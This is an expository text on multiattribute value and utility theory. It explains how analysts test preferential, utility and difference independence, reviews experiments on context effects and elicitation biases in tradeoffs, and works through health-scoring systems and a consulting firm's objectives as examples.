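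A second condition, the constant proportional tradeoff, concerns sure outcomes. It requires that a person be willing to give up the same share of their remaining life for better health, however long that life is. Someone who would give up two years out of ten to be free of back pain would give up four out of twenty. If the condition holds, the person ranks lives by a number for health multiplied by years. For states better than death, logarithms again turn this product into a sum, so the condition implies an additive value function, though it is stronger than additivity requires.

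Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997) tested constant proportional tradeoff and utility independence with 80 students at the Stockholm School of Economics and 92 at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Constant proportional tradeoff passed whether they compared answers from the same students or from separate groups. Utility independence failed in the same-student comparison. It passed between groups, but that test may have had too few students to detect a failure.

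They also counted how many students satisfied each condition individually:

| | Exactly | Allowing for imprecise answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional tradeoff | 39 (23%) | up to 155 (90%) |
| Utility independence | 23 (13%) | up to 130 (76%) |
| Both | 10 (6%) | up to 118 (69%) |

The columns differ widely because the students knew little about the health states or the measurement methods, and Bleichrodt and Johannesson thought the students' preferences were probably imprecise. The second column gives upper estimates. The constant proportional tradeoff does better in both columns, and Bleichrodt and Johannesson concluded that it holds approximately.

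The failure of utility independence counts against using a single utility curve for years, multiplied by a value for health, to model choices under risk. It does not show that the students' tradeoffs among sure outcomes changed. The result for constant proportional tradeoffs suggests that the tradeoff between quality and length of life is fairly regular. Neither test can show whether the number of years a person would give up to be rid of pain depends on a third attribute, such as mobility.

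The experiment may even have overstated how well utility independence holds. In *Utility independence of multiattribute utility theory is equivalent to standard sequence invariance*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011) warn about direct tests, including the student experiment. Both gambles in a direct test involve the same health state, and people may simplify the task by ignoring whatever the gambles share. They would then appear to satisfy independence without having considered whether health matters to the choice. A bias in this direction makes the observed failures of independence more convincing.

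Bleichrodt and colleagues also found a way to avoid the problem. Suppose a researcher identifies lengths of life that are equally spaced in utility for a person in good health. Given preferential independence and some technical conditions, utility independence holds exactly when the same lengths are also equally spaced in utility in every other health state. The researcher can measure the spacing with questions that mix different health states, which leaves fewer shared elements for people to cancel.

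Their result also explains why QALYs multiply a number for health by a number for years. If length of life is utility independent, the utility of living T years in state Q must have the form f(Q)V(T) + g(Q). A life of zero years is equally good in every state of health, so g(Q) must be the same for all states. The analyst can therefore set it to zero, which leaves f(Q)V(T).

### Interactions in health-state scores

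Independence among the dimensions of health is a separate matter, and the main scoring systems treat it differently. The Health Utilities Index assumes utility independence, as Bleichrodt and colleagues note. Its third version, which Feeny and colleagues published in 2002, describes health by eight attributes, including vision, hearing, emotion and pain. Each level of each attribute has a multiplier, and the score is

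1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371.

The multiplier is 1 for an attribute with no problem, 0.61 for blindness, and 0.55 for pain severe enough to prevent most activities. The resulting interaction is large:

| | Sighted | Blind | Loss from blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Severe pain | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Blindness lowers the score of a person in severe pain by a little over half as many points as it does for someone who is otherwise well. For a fixed length of life, however, this interaction exists only on the utility scale. Adding 0.371 to every score makes each one a product with one factor per attribute, so the tradeoff between vision and hearing does not depend on pain.

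Tradeoffs do change when the person can also give up years of life. If the scores are multiplied by years, as in QALYs, ten years of blindness with no other health problem are worth about 4.7 years with sight, so the person would give up 5.3 years to see. If severe pain would continue either way, the ten years are worth only 2.3 years with sight, and the person would give up 7.7. Restoring sight adds fewer points to the score of the person in pain, but it is worth more years to them. The tradeoff between sight and years therefore depends on pain, just as the disk-drive buyer's tradeoff between speed and price depended on size.

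QALYs multiply a health score by years. If the score subtracts a fixed amount for each health problem, each problem takes away a larger share of a score that is already low. The arithmetic therefore implies that patients in worse health would give up more years to be rid of the same problem, but whether they really would needs a direct test.

EQ-5D, another widely used system, has five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version gives each dimension three levels. Dolan's 1997 scoring for the United Kingdom, based on valuations by about 3,000 people, starts from 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem. It also subtracts 0.081 for any departure from full health, and a further 0.269 if any dimension is at its worst level.

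That last deduction applies only once, however many dimensions are at their worst. Extreme pain therefore lowers an otherwise healthy person's score by 0.736, but it lowers the score of someone who already has extreme anxiety by only 0.386.

This interaction changes tradeoffs among the dimensions themselves, unlike the one in the Health Utilities Index. For example, one person cannot carry out usual activities but has no pain, while another has some problems with usual activities and moderate pain. Neither has problems with mobility or self-care.

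| | Unable to do usual activities, no pain | Some problems with activities, moderate pain |
|---|---|---|
| No anxiety | 0.556 | 0.760 |
| Extreme anxiety | 0.320 | 0.255 |

The second state scores higher when neither person is anxious, and the first scores higher when both are extremely anxious. No additive value function can reproduce that reversal, so the official scores violate preferential independence. But the reversal comes from a single deduction fitted to many people's valuations and applied to every dimension alike, so it doesn't show that any one person's preferences violate independence. Many scoring systems for the newer, five-level version of EQ-5D omit this deduction and only subtract a separate amount for each problem.

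## Effects of the question and of the options on offer

Researchers use "context" for three things that can change a tradeoff: the levels of the other attributes in the same option, the other options on offer, and the way someone asks the question. Preferential independence concerns only the first. A buyer who pays more for speed on a large disk drive than on a small one violates it. The buyer does not necessarily violate it by paying more for speed after seeing an overpriced drive, or when naming a price instead of picking a drive. Effects of the other options or the question can make a stable tradeoff look variable, but they can also mean that the buyer has no stable tradeoff to measure.

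### Tradeoffs people have just seen

*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) reports 22 experiments with 100 to 220 students in each. In one, students made three choices between personal computers that differed in memory and price. Extra memory cost $4 a kilobyte for half the students and 50 cents for the rest. All of them then made the same two choices, in which extra memory cost $2 a kilobyte. Fifty-two per cent of those who had first seen expensive memory chose the computer with more of it, compared with 18 per cent of those who had first seen cheap memory.

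A single earlier choice was enough to change how students traded money for memory. After a choice in which memory cost $15 a kilobyte, 62 per cent would pay $200 for another 80 kilobytes, compared with 32 per cent after a choice in which it cost about 22 cents a kilobyte.

This could be sensible, since the prices a shopper has just seen are evidence of what memory usually costs. So Simonson and Tversky repeated the experiment with gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs, and gave one student the gift that student had chosen. In the final choices, an extra coupon meant $10 less cash. The gift with more cash attracted 73 per cent of the students who had earlier seen coupons trade for $5, but 47 per cent of those who had seen them trade for $15. The earlier rate is not evidence of how much a student would enjoy a book. Simonson and Tversky call the effect of earlier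 rates on later choices tradeoff contrast.

The gifts had only two attributes, so no third one changed and the result is not a failure of preferential independence. A more complicated value function would not explain the result either. Every value function, additive or not, gives each option a fixed number, so the ranking of two gifts cannot depend on which gifts were offered earlier. However, each student saw only one set of earlier choices, so the experiment shows a difference between groups, not a change of mind in any one person.

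### Adding a third option

The other options on offer can have a similar effect on a choice. When 60 students chose between a small Emerson microwave and a larger Panasonic, both at 35 per cent off, 43 per cent took the Panasonic. Another 60 could also choose a still larger Panasonic at only 10 per cent off, and 60 per cent of them took the first Panasonic. If each person gave every option a fixed value and picked the highest, adding an option could not raise the share who chose any of the others.

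Adding an extreme option can also lead more people to choose the middle one. Students split evenly between cameras at $170 and $240. When Simonson and Tversky added one at $470, 57 per cent chose the $240 camera and 22 per cent chose the cheapest.

To explain tradeoff contrast, Simonson and Tversky let the weights depend on S, the set of options under consideration:

V(x, S) = Σ wᵢ(S)vᵢ(xᵢ).

For any one set of options, this is an ordinary additive model, and every tradeoff is independent of the other attributes. The tradeoffs change only between sets. Simonson and Tversky assume that the rate of exchange is a weighted average of the person's prior rate and the average rate in the set. Suppose someone's prior rate for memory is $2 a kilobyte, with a weight of 0.8. If the average rate in a set of computers is $4, the person's rate rises to $2.40, so memory at $2 looks worth buying. If the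 average is 50 cents, the person's rate falls to $1.70, and memory at $2 looks too expensive.

The camera example requires another assumption, that the value of each attribute depends on how far an option is above the worst level on offer, with diminishing returns. Suppose each step up in quality means one step down in cheapness, and an option's score on each attribute is the square root of the number of steps it is above the worst level. With two cameras, each is one step above the worst level on one attribute, so they tie at 1. If we add a third camera that is one step better in quality and one step more expensive than the better of the two, the cheapest camera is now two steps above the worst level of cheapness and scores 1.41. The middle camera is one step above the worst level on both attributes, so it scores 2.

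Tversky and Simonson's *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) combines the two ideas. It adds an option's weighted value, which reflects past options, to a score from comparing the option with each of the others on offer. Later theorists have kept the pairwise comparisons. In *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), an option with level x on an attribute scores x/(x + y) against an option with level y, and its value is the total over all attributes and all other options. Options with levels (4, 2) and (2, 4) then tie at 1 each. Adding (1, 3), which is worse than (2, 4) on both attributes but worse than (4, 2) on only one, breaks the tie in favor of (2, 4), with totals of 2.24 for (2, 4) and 2.20 for (4, 2).

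### Numbers, pictures and prices

The effect of an inferior option, or decoy, depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the attributes. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) asked 240 students to choose between televisions. When the students saw picture quality as a number, adding a poor television at almost the same price raised the share of the mid-priced one from 33 to 57 per cent. When they saw it in a photograph, adding the decoy was followed by a fall in that share from 53 to 35 per cent, although the fall was not quite statistically significant.

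Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found that a decoy made people significantly more likely to choose the similar, better option in four of the five that described options only with numbers, two of the five that added pictures or words to the numbers, and none of the 27 in which people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute, or read a verbal description of it. They also failed to reproduce two of Simonson and Tversky's results, including one in which adding an unattractive pen to the options made people more likely to give up $6 for a good pen.

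*Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) likewise describes the attraction effect as large with numbers and very rare with physical objects or pictures of them. Some psychologists argue that an inferior option can instead make the better option it resembles less appealing. *When the Good Looks Bad* explores this possibility in four preregistered experiments.

These failures concern decoys, not the experiments with earlier choices. Decision analysts still have reason to worry about decoys, because they usually describe options in tables of numbers, where decoys work best.

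People seem less influenced by the other options on offer when they name prices. In one of the 22 studies in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences ...*, people considered a 475-square-foot flat five minutes' walk from work and a 650-square-foot flat 15 minutes away. Among those who rated how likely they were to choose each flat, 52 per cent favoured the larger one, rising to 73 per cent when the list included a decoy, a slightly larger flat 35 minutes away. Among those who stated the highest rent they would pay, 81 per cent valued the 650-square-foot flat more without the decoy and 77 per cent with it.

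The proposed explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar flats cost, so the other flats on the list matter less. In two experiments with restaurants, the decoy also had no significant effect on prices, but over 90 per cent of people already agreed on which meal was worth more, which left little room for an effect.

### Choosing and matching

One of the restaurant experiments contains a larger shift, unrelated to the decoy. With no decoy, a third of the people choosing between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes' drive away and a four-star one 15 minutes away picked the nearer one. Excluding ties, only 2 per cent of those who instead stated how much they would pay for a meal at each restaurant would pay more at the nearer one.

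Tversky, Sattath and Slovic examined such differences in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one problem, people chose between a road-safety programme that cost $55 million a year and left 500 casualties and another that cost $12 million and left 570. About two-thirds chose the more expensive programme, which implies that they valued preventing a casualty at $614,000 or more ($43 million divided by 70).

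Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the same figures without the cost of the expensive programme and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally good. Only about 4 per cent named more than $55 million, so nearly everyone put a lower value on preventing a casualty than that cost implies. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic concluded that the more important attribute, in this case lives, counts for more in choosing than in matching. They called this the prominence effect.

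People also tend to give extra weight to an attribute measured in the same units as their answer, which psychologists call scale compatibility. Gregory and colleagues describe experiments in which Irwin and colleagues used both effects to predict a reversal. People would pay more for a better camera or video recorder than for cleaner air, but when they had to choose, they favoured the cleaner air. Delquié gave further evidence of such biases in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* (1993), and in 1997 proposed bimatching, a procedure to reduce the effect of compatibility.

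The starting point described in a question can also reverse a choice. Morton and Fasolo recount an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1991) in which people imagined leaving one of two old jobs, then chose between the same two new ones. One new job had limited social contact and a 20-minute commute, and the other was more sociable with a 60-minute commute. The job with the shorter commute was chosen by 70 per cent of those who imagined leaving an isolated job ten minutes from home, but by only 33 per cent of those who imagined leaving a very sociable job 80 minutes away. People seem to have treated whatever they would give up from the old job as a loss, and losses weigh more than equal gains.

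### Weights that follow the list of attributes

An attribute's weight covers the whole move from its worst level to its best, so the weight should shrink when the range does. Suppose flats cost between €600 and €1,500 a month and lie between 5 and 15 kilometres from work, and value changes at a constant rate along each attribute. Equal weights mean that €900 is worth ten kilometres, or €90 a kilometre. If the most expensive flats leave the market and the top rent falls to €1,050, the weight on rent should drop from a half to a third. A client who keeps the weights equal now appears to value a kilometre at €45, half as much as before, though the client's preferences may not have changed.

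Morton and Fasolo report that people hardly adjust their weights to the range when they judge importance directly. They adjust more, but still too little, when an analyst asks about the swing from worst to best or asks for a tradeoff. This supports Edwards and Barron's correction, which replaced judgments of importance with judgments of swings.

Splitting an attribute into parts usually increases the total weight people give it, because they tend to spread weight evenly over whatever list they see. Suppose a buyer is weighing a flat's cost, space, location and character, and the analyst splits character into the neighbourhood and the look of the building. A buyer who spread weight perfectly evenly would give character 25 per cent before the split and 40 per cent after it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt documented this effect in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute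 Utility Measurement* (1988), two years after von Winterfeldt's textbook with Edwards.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list the range and splitting problems among the biases that are difficult to correct. For ranges, they recommend stating the range explicitly, asking about swings or tradeoffs, and checking one method against another. For splitting, they recommend weighting the broad attributes before their parts, and asking people for ratios instead of having them divide up points.

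### An anchor inside the tradeoff question

Asking directly for tradeoffs does not remove the problem. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) analysed the answers of 336 people in six European countries about flats that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Everyone answered two kinds of question. One asked how much the most important attribute would have to improve from its worst level to match a full improvement in another attribute. The other asked how much each attribute would have to improve to match a full improvement in the least important one.

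| Average weight | Adjusting the most important attribute | Matching the least important attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number. In both procedures people start from the worst level and may stop too soon. If they stop too soon on rent, the commute looks less valuable, because a small cut in rent seems to make up for it. If they stop too soon on the commute, it looks more valuable, because a small improvement seems enough to match the shops.

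For example, one participant judged that cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000 was as good as shortening the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. Given this person's value curve for rent, that made the full improvement in commuting worth 42 per cent of the full improvement in rent. But the same person's other answers made commuting worth twice as much as being near the shops, and being near the shops worth a quarter as much as rent, which implies that commuting was worth 50 per cent of rent.

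The two procedures also ranked flats differently. In simulations with five flats, none of which was better than another on every attribute, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely). This means the procedures ordered roughly one or two of the ten pairs differently.

Sun and colleagues recommend a method that fits both sets of answers at once, and report that it reduces the bias. Its weights mostly lay between the other two sets of weights, as is usual for a compromise. Because nobody knows the participants' true weights, the experiment is stronger evidence of inconsistency than of the method's ability to reduce bias.

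The questionnaire also included the experiment's only direct test of preferential independence. After someone had matched two attributes, the third changed from its worst level to its best, and the person said whether the two flats were still equally good. Sun and colleagues do not report how many people changed their answer.

### Separating these effects from real dependence

Suppose a client would pay €100 a month to live five kilometres closer to work if a flat has no parking, but only €60 if it has a parking space. An analyst can use four checks to decide whether parking really changes the tradeoff.

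- Repeat the original question later. If the client now says €70 for the flat without parking, the gap between €100 and €60 may be noise.
- Reverse the attribute that the client adjusts, by asking how much closer a flat would have to be to justify another €100. An answer near five kilometres supports the original figure. An answer of eight implies only about €63 for five kilometres, so the form of the question matters almost as much as the parking seemed to.
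- Change the parking and nothing else. The starting rent, the distances, the other flats on the list and the attribute the client adjusts should all stay the same.
- Ask why. "With a parking space I would drive, and then five kilometres hardly matters" connects the two attributes.

Reversing the question also guards against people's bias towards amounts they named themselves, which von Winterfeldt found in 1976. The reasons people give for their choices need some care, because people can invent them afterwards. Simonson and Tversky note that people often justify choosing a middle option by calling it a compromise, which is a reason about the options on offer and not about how the attributes work together.

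The Catalan forest survey, in which mushroom picking lost its value when cars had access, meets these standards well. The form of the question stayed the same while car access varied, and someone might understandably not want to pick mushrooms among cars.

### Constructed preferences or imperfect measurements

Psychologists disagree about how to interpret inconsistent answers. Gregory and colleagues argue that people often have strong values but no ready-made tradeoff, so they construct one while answering, using whatever cues the question offers. On this view, survey designers should work as "architects" building a defensible value, not as "archaeologists" uncovering one. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had earlier asked how anyone can define a preference if different procedures rank the options differently.

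Gregory and colleagues cite a study in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1979) asked people how many times worse for society a death from a given cause was than a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but both groups gave almost the same multiples. The first group rated a death from alcohol 0.91 times as bad as the standard loss and the second rated it 0.89 times as bad, so the implied dollar value of the death differed about a hundredfold.

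The other view is that people have preferences and that questions measure them with both random and systematic error. On this view, better questions should bring answers closer to those preferences. In *Improving Preference Assessment*, for example, Carlson and Bond (2006) propose showing people the attribute levels in advance to limit the influence of context. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt define a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the correct one under a formal rule. But for tradeoffs the formal rule requires only consistency, so it can show that two answers conflict but not which is right.

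The evidence favours different views for different kinds of good. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average multiples correlated at 0.94, so people had stable opinions about which deaths were worse even though they had no stable price for any of them. Simonson and Tversky expected context to matter less when consumers have well-established preferences, such as for a brand they always buy. Gregory and colleagues think money values are easier to state for groceries than for wilderness. People may therefore have a tradeoff between rent and commuting before anyone asks about it, but not one between money and an endangered species.

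The two views lead to different advice when a client's answers conflict. If the answers are imperfect measurements, the analyst can ask again in several ways and average the results. If the client is constructing the tradeoff, there is no particular reason to prefer the average, and the analyst should show the client the conflict and ask which answer they would stand by. The client with the parking space might decide, on reflection, that parking should make no difference to the value of a shorter commute. An additive model could then represent that judgment, even though the first answers of €100 and €60 violated independence.

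## Testing for independence before building the model

Smith and Dyer list three tasks for an analyst who wants to score options by adding up their values on each attribute: confirm "(or assume)" mutual preferential independence, draw a value curve for each attribute, and set the weights. The order matters because if the client's tradeoff between two attributes depends on a third, no curves or weights will make the sum rank every option correctly, and the time spent on them is wasted. Testing takes only a few questions for each pair of attributes.

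### The basic check

The standard procedure comes from Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), and later textbooks follow it closely. The analyst picks two attributes to trade off against each other and treats the rest as background.

1. Set every background attribute at a poor level.
2. Describe two options that differ only on the chosen pair, and adjust one of them until the client finds the two equally good.
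3. Move the background attributes to good levels, identically in both options, and leave the pair alone.
4. Ask which option the client now prefers.
5. If the client is still indifferent, try other levels of the pair and of the background. After a few passes, ask whether the background could ever affect this comparison.
6. Go on to the next pair.

If the client prefers one of the options at step 4, and the preference is not a slip, the pair is not preferentially independent of the background.

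Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Tradeoffs*, states the underlying condition in terms of the amounts a person would trade, and credits it to Debreu. For a given starting salary and commute, the salary a person would give up for a particular cut in the commute must not depend on the levels of the other attributes. With at least three attributes and some technical conditions, an additive value function exists exactly when every pair of attributes meets this requirement.

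### A job seeker who fails the check

Suppose a job seeker is comparing offers by salary, commuting time and the number of remote days a week. The analyst first sets remote days at zero and finds that the job seeker considers a job paying $60,000 with a 60-minute trip each way as good as one paying $56,000 with a 30-minute trip. So the job seeker would give up $4,000 a year for the shorter trip.

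The analyst now gives both jobs four remote days. The shorter commute is then worth only $800 to the job seeker, so the job seeker clearly prefers the $60,000 job. Salary and commuting time, taken together, are not preferentially independent of remote days.

No additive value function can describe these preferences, for the same reason as with the disk drives. The 60-minute job at $60,000 is as good as a 30-minute job at $56,000 in one setting and at $59,200 in the other, so the curve for salary would have to give $56,000 and $59,200 the same value.

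Each attribute on its own causes no trouble, since the job seeker always wants more pay, a shorter trip and more remote days. The failure also rules out additive independence and utility independence of the pair, so there is no need to ask about gambles. It occurs because someone with four remote days travels once a week instead of five times, which matches the drop from $4,000 to $800. This suggests that the commute could be measured better.

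An analyst who tested only commuting time and remote days might have missed the problem. If a dollar counts the same at every salary, the job seeker's preferences over those two attributes do not depend on pay, so the pair passes the test. The remaining pair, salary and remote days, fails because four remote days are worth $3,200 less to someone with a 30-minute commute than to someone with a 60-minute one.

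### How many pairs to test

Testing every pair of attributes means three tests for three attributes and 45 for ten. Gorman's theorem on overlapping sets reduces this to n − 1 pairs for n attributes, so the job seeker needs to test only two. Any two of the three pairs would have included at least one that fails.

Suppose that attributes 1 and 2 pass as a pair, and so do attributes 2 and 3. Because the two pairs share attribute 2, the theorem implies that the attributes in only one of them, 1 and 3, also pass as a pair. That pair overlaps with 3 and 4, so if 3 and 4 also pass, 1 and 4 must pass as well. Keeney calls such a series of sets a chain, in which each set after the first must overlap with an earlier one.

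Testing pairs that do not overlap proves much less. With the value function (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄), one unit of attribute 1 always makes up for one unit of attribute 2, and one unit of attribute 3 always makes up for one of attribute 4, so both pairs pass. But the amount of attribute 3 that makes up for a small loss of attribute 1 is (x₃ + x₄)/(x₁ + x₂) times that loss, which depends on attributes 2 and 4. A third test, on any pair with one attribute from each of the first two pairs, would detect this dependence.

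For this result, Keeney assumes that preferences are continuous, that every combination of levels within the stated ranges is possible, and that each attribute matters to the client. The job example does not quite meet these conditions because remote days come in whole numbers. When several attributes have only a few levels, it is safer to test more than the minimum.

The theorem also assumes that the tested pairs are exactly independent, and real ones seldom are. Suppose that changing a fourth attribute raises the amount the client would pay for a shorter trip by 10 per cent and lowers the amount they would pay for a remote day by about 9 per cent. Either shift might pass as noise. But the number of remote days the client would give up for the shorter trip is the ratio of the two amounts, so it rises by about 21 per cent. Pairing one familiar attribute, such as money, with each of the others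 limits how far such errors can build up, because each untested tradeoff can then be derived from at most two tested ones.

Larger sets of attributes are sometimes easier to judge than pairs. Keeney suggests arranging attributes in a grid when a plan has several effects, such as cost and pollution, in several periods. Three effects over four years give 12 attributes, which would require judging 11 linked pairs. If the analyst can instead justify independence for each of the three rows and four columns, those seven judgments are enough, because every row overlaps with every column.

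### A consulting firm's objectives

Keeney's *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) describes such a check at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms that worked on dams, power plants and pipelines. In 1972 a planning committee had listed 12 attributes of the company's success, including retained earnings, pay and staff training. It gave them weights and assumed an additive value function was appropriate. Keeney and a vice-president, Keshavan Nair, then went through the attributes in pairs, using Nair's preferences.

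Most pairs of attributes seemed independent of the rest, but three cases needed attention. While examining the company's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, the committee realised that retained earnings and pay already covered this attribute, and dropped it.

Independence clearly failed when Keeney and Nair tried splitting pay rises into three attributes, for senior principals, junior principals and associates, and candidates for associate. The amount of retained earnings worth giving up to raise the candidates' pay depended on what the other two groups received. Fairness justified giving up more to bring the candidates level when those groups were getting large rises than when they were getting little. Keeney and Nair went back to a single attribute for base pay.

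In the remaining case, the tradeoff between incentive pay and retained earnings was not exactly independent of base pay, because incentive pay and base pay partly serve the same purpose. The overlap was small, since base pay rewards competent everyday work while incentive pay rewards extra effort. After "considerable checking", they accepted independence as a reasonable approximation. Keeney gives no figures for how far the tradeoff moved in either case, so a reader cannot tell how large a shift they would have tolerated.

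They ended up with ten attributes. Nair accepted independence for every pair, and the other committee members provisionally agreed. In theory, nine linked pairs would have been enough.

### Choosing levels and wording the questions

Extreme background levels make a dependence easiest to see, but the client has to consider one level poor and the other good. One of Woodward-Clyde's attributes was the average level of degree among its professional staff, with a bachelor's degree counted as 1 and a doctorate as 3. Nair thought 2.1 was best, and that 1.5 and 2.5 were about equally bad. The analyst would have to compare 1.5 with 2.1, because moving from 1.5 to 2.5 would compare two bad levels and might hide a dependence.

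The range should also be realistic. Keeney and Nair first planned to cover averages from 1 to 3, then realised that a firm near either end would hardly resemble Woodward-Clyde, and narrowed the range to 1.5 to 2.5. A client can give little useful information about a company that could not exist, and a tradeoff that changes only outside the realistic range is not a problem.

Changing all the background attributes at once saves time, but it can hide effects that cancel out. One attribute might increase how much a person would give up for a shorter commute while another decreases it. If the analyst has reason to suspect that a particular attribute affects the tradeoff, as with remote days, they should also change it by itself. A middle level is worth testing too, in case the tradeoff rises and then falls between the extremes.

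Questions should specify the background levels instead of saying "all else equal". A job seeker who hears only that one job is closer to home may imagine that it is also in a livelier part of town. Answers can also depend on the period the question covers. For a single year, Nair said that the best level of retained earnings, with everything else at its worst, was as good as a 75 per cent chance of everything at its best and a 25 per cent chance of everything at its worst. For averages over three years, he lowered the 75 per cent to 67, because a firm can make up for one bad year in the next, but not so easily for three.

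### Allowing for error

In the basic check, a client with perfectly stable tradeoffs faces an exact tie at step 4, so the smallest error looks like a failure of independence. People also tend to favour an amount they named themselves. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that judgments of indifference are less reliable than judgments of preference.

As with the parking space, one remedy is to repeat the original question and see whether $800 lies outside the normal variation in the answers.

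A better remedy is to turn the suspected failure into two clear choices. Halfway between $800 and $4,000 is $2,400, so the analyst offers the shorter trip for $2,400 in both settings:

| | $60,000 and a 60-minute trip | $57,600 and a 30-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| No remote days | | Preferred by $1,600 |
| Four remote days | Preferred by $1,600 | |

Neither choice is close, so a small error will not change it. If the job seeker chooses as the table predicts, the reversal rules out an additive value function, without the need to find two options the job seeker values exactly equally.

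Contradictions among many answers may appear only when the analyst considers several of them together. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe how to find them by computer. The analyst writes each answer as an inequality between sums of unknown values, then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, to check whether any values satisfy them all. If none do, the analyst can look for the additive function that violates the fewest answers, or ask the client to reconsider some of them. This method also suits attributes with few levels, for which exact matches may not exist. With only a few answers, however, finding a solution is weak evidence of independence, because many different functions can fit them.

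### Why the curves need their own check

Some ways of drawing the curves can be wrong even when a person's preferences pass the basic check. In Smith and Dyer's example, a person who values a life at q × l^0.5 × u(c) would pass. But this person naturally puts the midpoint of quality between 0.2 and 1 at 0.6, and an additive model requires 0.447.

The correct midpoint comes from a tradeoff. It is the level m for which the person would give up the same number of years, d, to move from 0.2 to m as to move from m to 1. Starting from 50 years of life and keeping consumption fixed, that means

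- 0.2 × √50 = m × √(50 − d), and
- m × √50 = 1 × √(50 − d).

Dividing one equation by the other gives 0.2/m = m, so m is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.447. The value of d is then 40 years. If the person starts with 45 years instead, d falls to 36 but m stays the same.

That stability is itself a test of additivity. Harvey, again crediting Debreu, shows that an additive value function exists exactly when such midpoints do not depend on which tradeoff the analyst uses to find them. Unlike the basic check, this test works with only two attributes, when there are no background attributes to change. But it is hard to do, because the client has to find m and d together by balancing two pairs of imaginary lives.

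As the earlier example of three equally good lives showed, no choice of weights can correct the natural curves, and the error can reverse a clear preference. Suppose the lives last between 4 and 49 years, with quality between 0.2 and 1 and the same consumption throughout. The natural answers give a straight line for quality and a square-root curve for years. To set the weights, the analyst asks for a tradeoff and learns that 49 years at quality 0.2 are as good as 4 years at quality 0.7, since 0.2 × √49 = 0.7 × √4. Moving from 0.2 to 0.7 covers 62.5 per cent of the quality range, so the weight on years must be 0.625 times the weight on quality. This gives weights of 0.615 for quality and 0.385 for years.

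| | 25 years at quality 0.5 | 4 years at quality 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own value, q√l | 2.5 | 2 |
| Sum using the natural curves | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Sum using logarithmic curves | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The person prefers the longer life, but the natural curves give the shorter one a higher utility. Logarithmic curves, with weights set by the same tradeoff, rank the two lives correctly.

For the same reason, the shape of a curve can be an artefact of the method. The straight line and the logarithmic curve for quality, for example, describe the same person. Smith and Dyer therefore criticise asking a team to agree whether a curve is straight, bowed or S-shaped before measuring any points on it, as Parnell and colleagues did for the US Air Force. The team's answer is useful for an additive model only if strength of preference is additive too.

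### Difference independence

The natural questions are safe if difference independence holds, meaning that an improvement in one attribute is equally large whatever the fixed levels of the others. The analyst can test this by describing the same improvement at two different sets of levels of the other attributes and asking whether it is bigger in one case. The person in Smith and Dyer's example fails this test, because better health adds more to a longer life than to a shorter one.

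Checking whether the client's midpoint moves would miss this failure. The person puts the midpoint of quality at 0.6 whether life is short or long, because a longer life enlarges both halves of the improvement in the same proportion. A stable midpoint is evidence only for what Smith and Dyer call weak difference independence, which lets the sizes of improvements change as long as their order by size stays the same. If mutual preferential independence also holds, strength of preference can follow either an additive or a multiplicative function.

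If the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, the analyst needs to establish full difference independence for only one of them. Let f be an additive value function and v a function that measures strength of preference. Difference consistency requires that the client always regard a move to a better option as a bigger improvement than a move to a worse one. If this holds, f and v rank options in the same order, so v = φ(f) for some increasing φ. A given improvement in the chosen attribute raises f by a fixed amount h, from a starting value t that depends on the other attributes. If the resulting increase in v is the same at every t, for improvements of every size, then φ must be a straight line and v is also additive.

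Dyer reports that people are quite willing to compare improvements, even when no money is involved. Smith and Dyer consider willingness to pay as an alternative for analysts who distrust such comparisons. A job seeker with stable tradeoffs could put a price on each improvement in location or prestige, and the analyst could add the prices to the salary. But this works only if the prices also don't depend on the salary, which amounts to difference independence measured in dollars.

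To test that requirement, the analyst can raise the salary in both jobs by $30,000 and ask whether the price of a better location changes. Harvey expects such prices to rise with wealth, as when a richer society will pay more for the same improvement in air quality. If they do, an additive value function may still exist, but it must be nonlinear in salary, so the analyst cannot simply add dollars. Kirkwood and Sarin (1980), in *Preference Conditions for Multiattribute Value Functions*, give a procedure for testing further conditions under which the value function must take a simple form.

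### Extra checks for gambles

If the options are risky, the analyst needs a utility function and therefore more checks. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) shows that n checks are enough for n attributes. The analyst can establish preferential independence for n − 1 linked pairs, which involves tradeoffs between two attributes, and then utility independence for a single attribute, which involves gambles on that attribute alone. The utility function must then be either additive or multiplicative.

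At Woodward-Clyde, Keeney tested whether retained earnings were utility independent of the other attributes. Nair was indifferent between retaining 2 per cent of fees for certain and an even chance of retaining 8 per cent or nothing. Answers like this did not depend on the other attributes, so retained earnings passed the test. Keeney also tested other attributes to check consistency.

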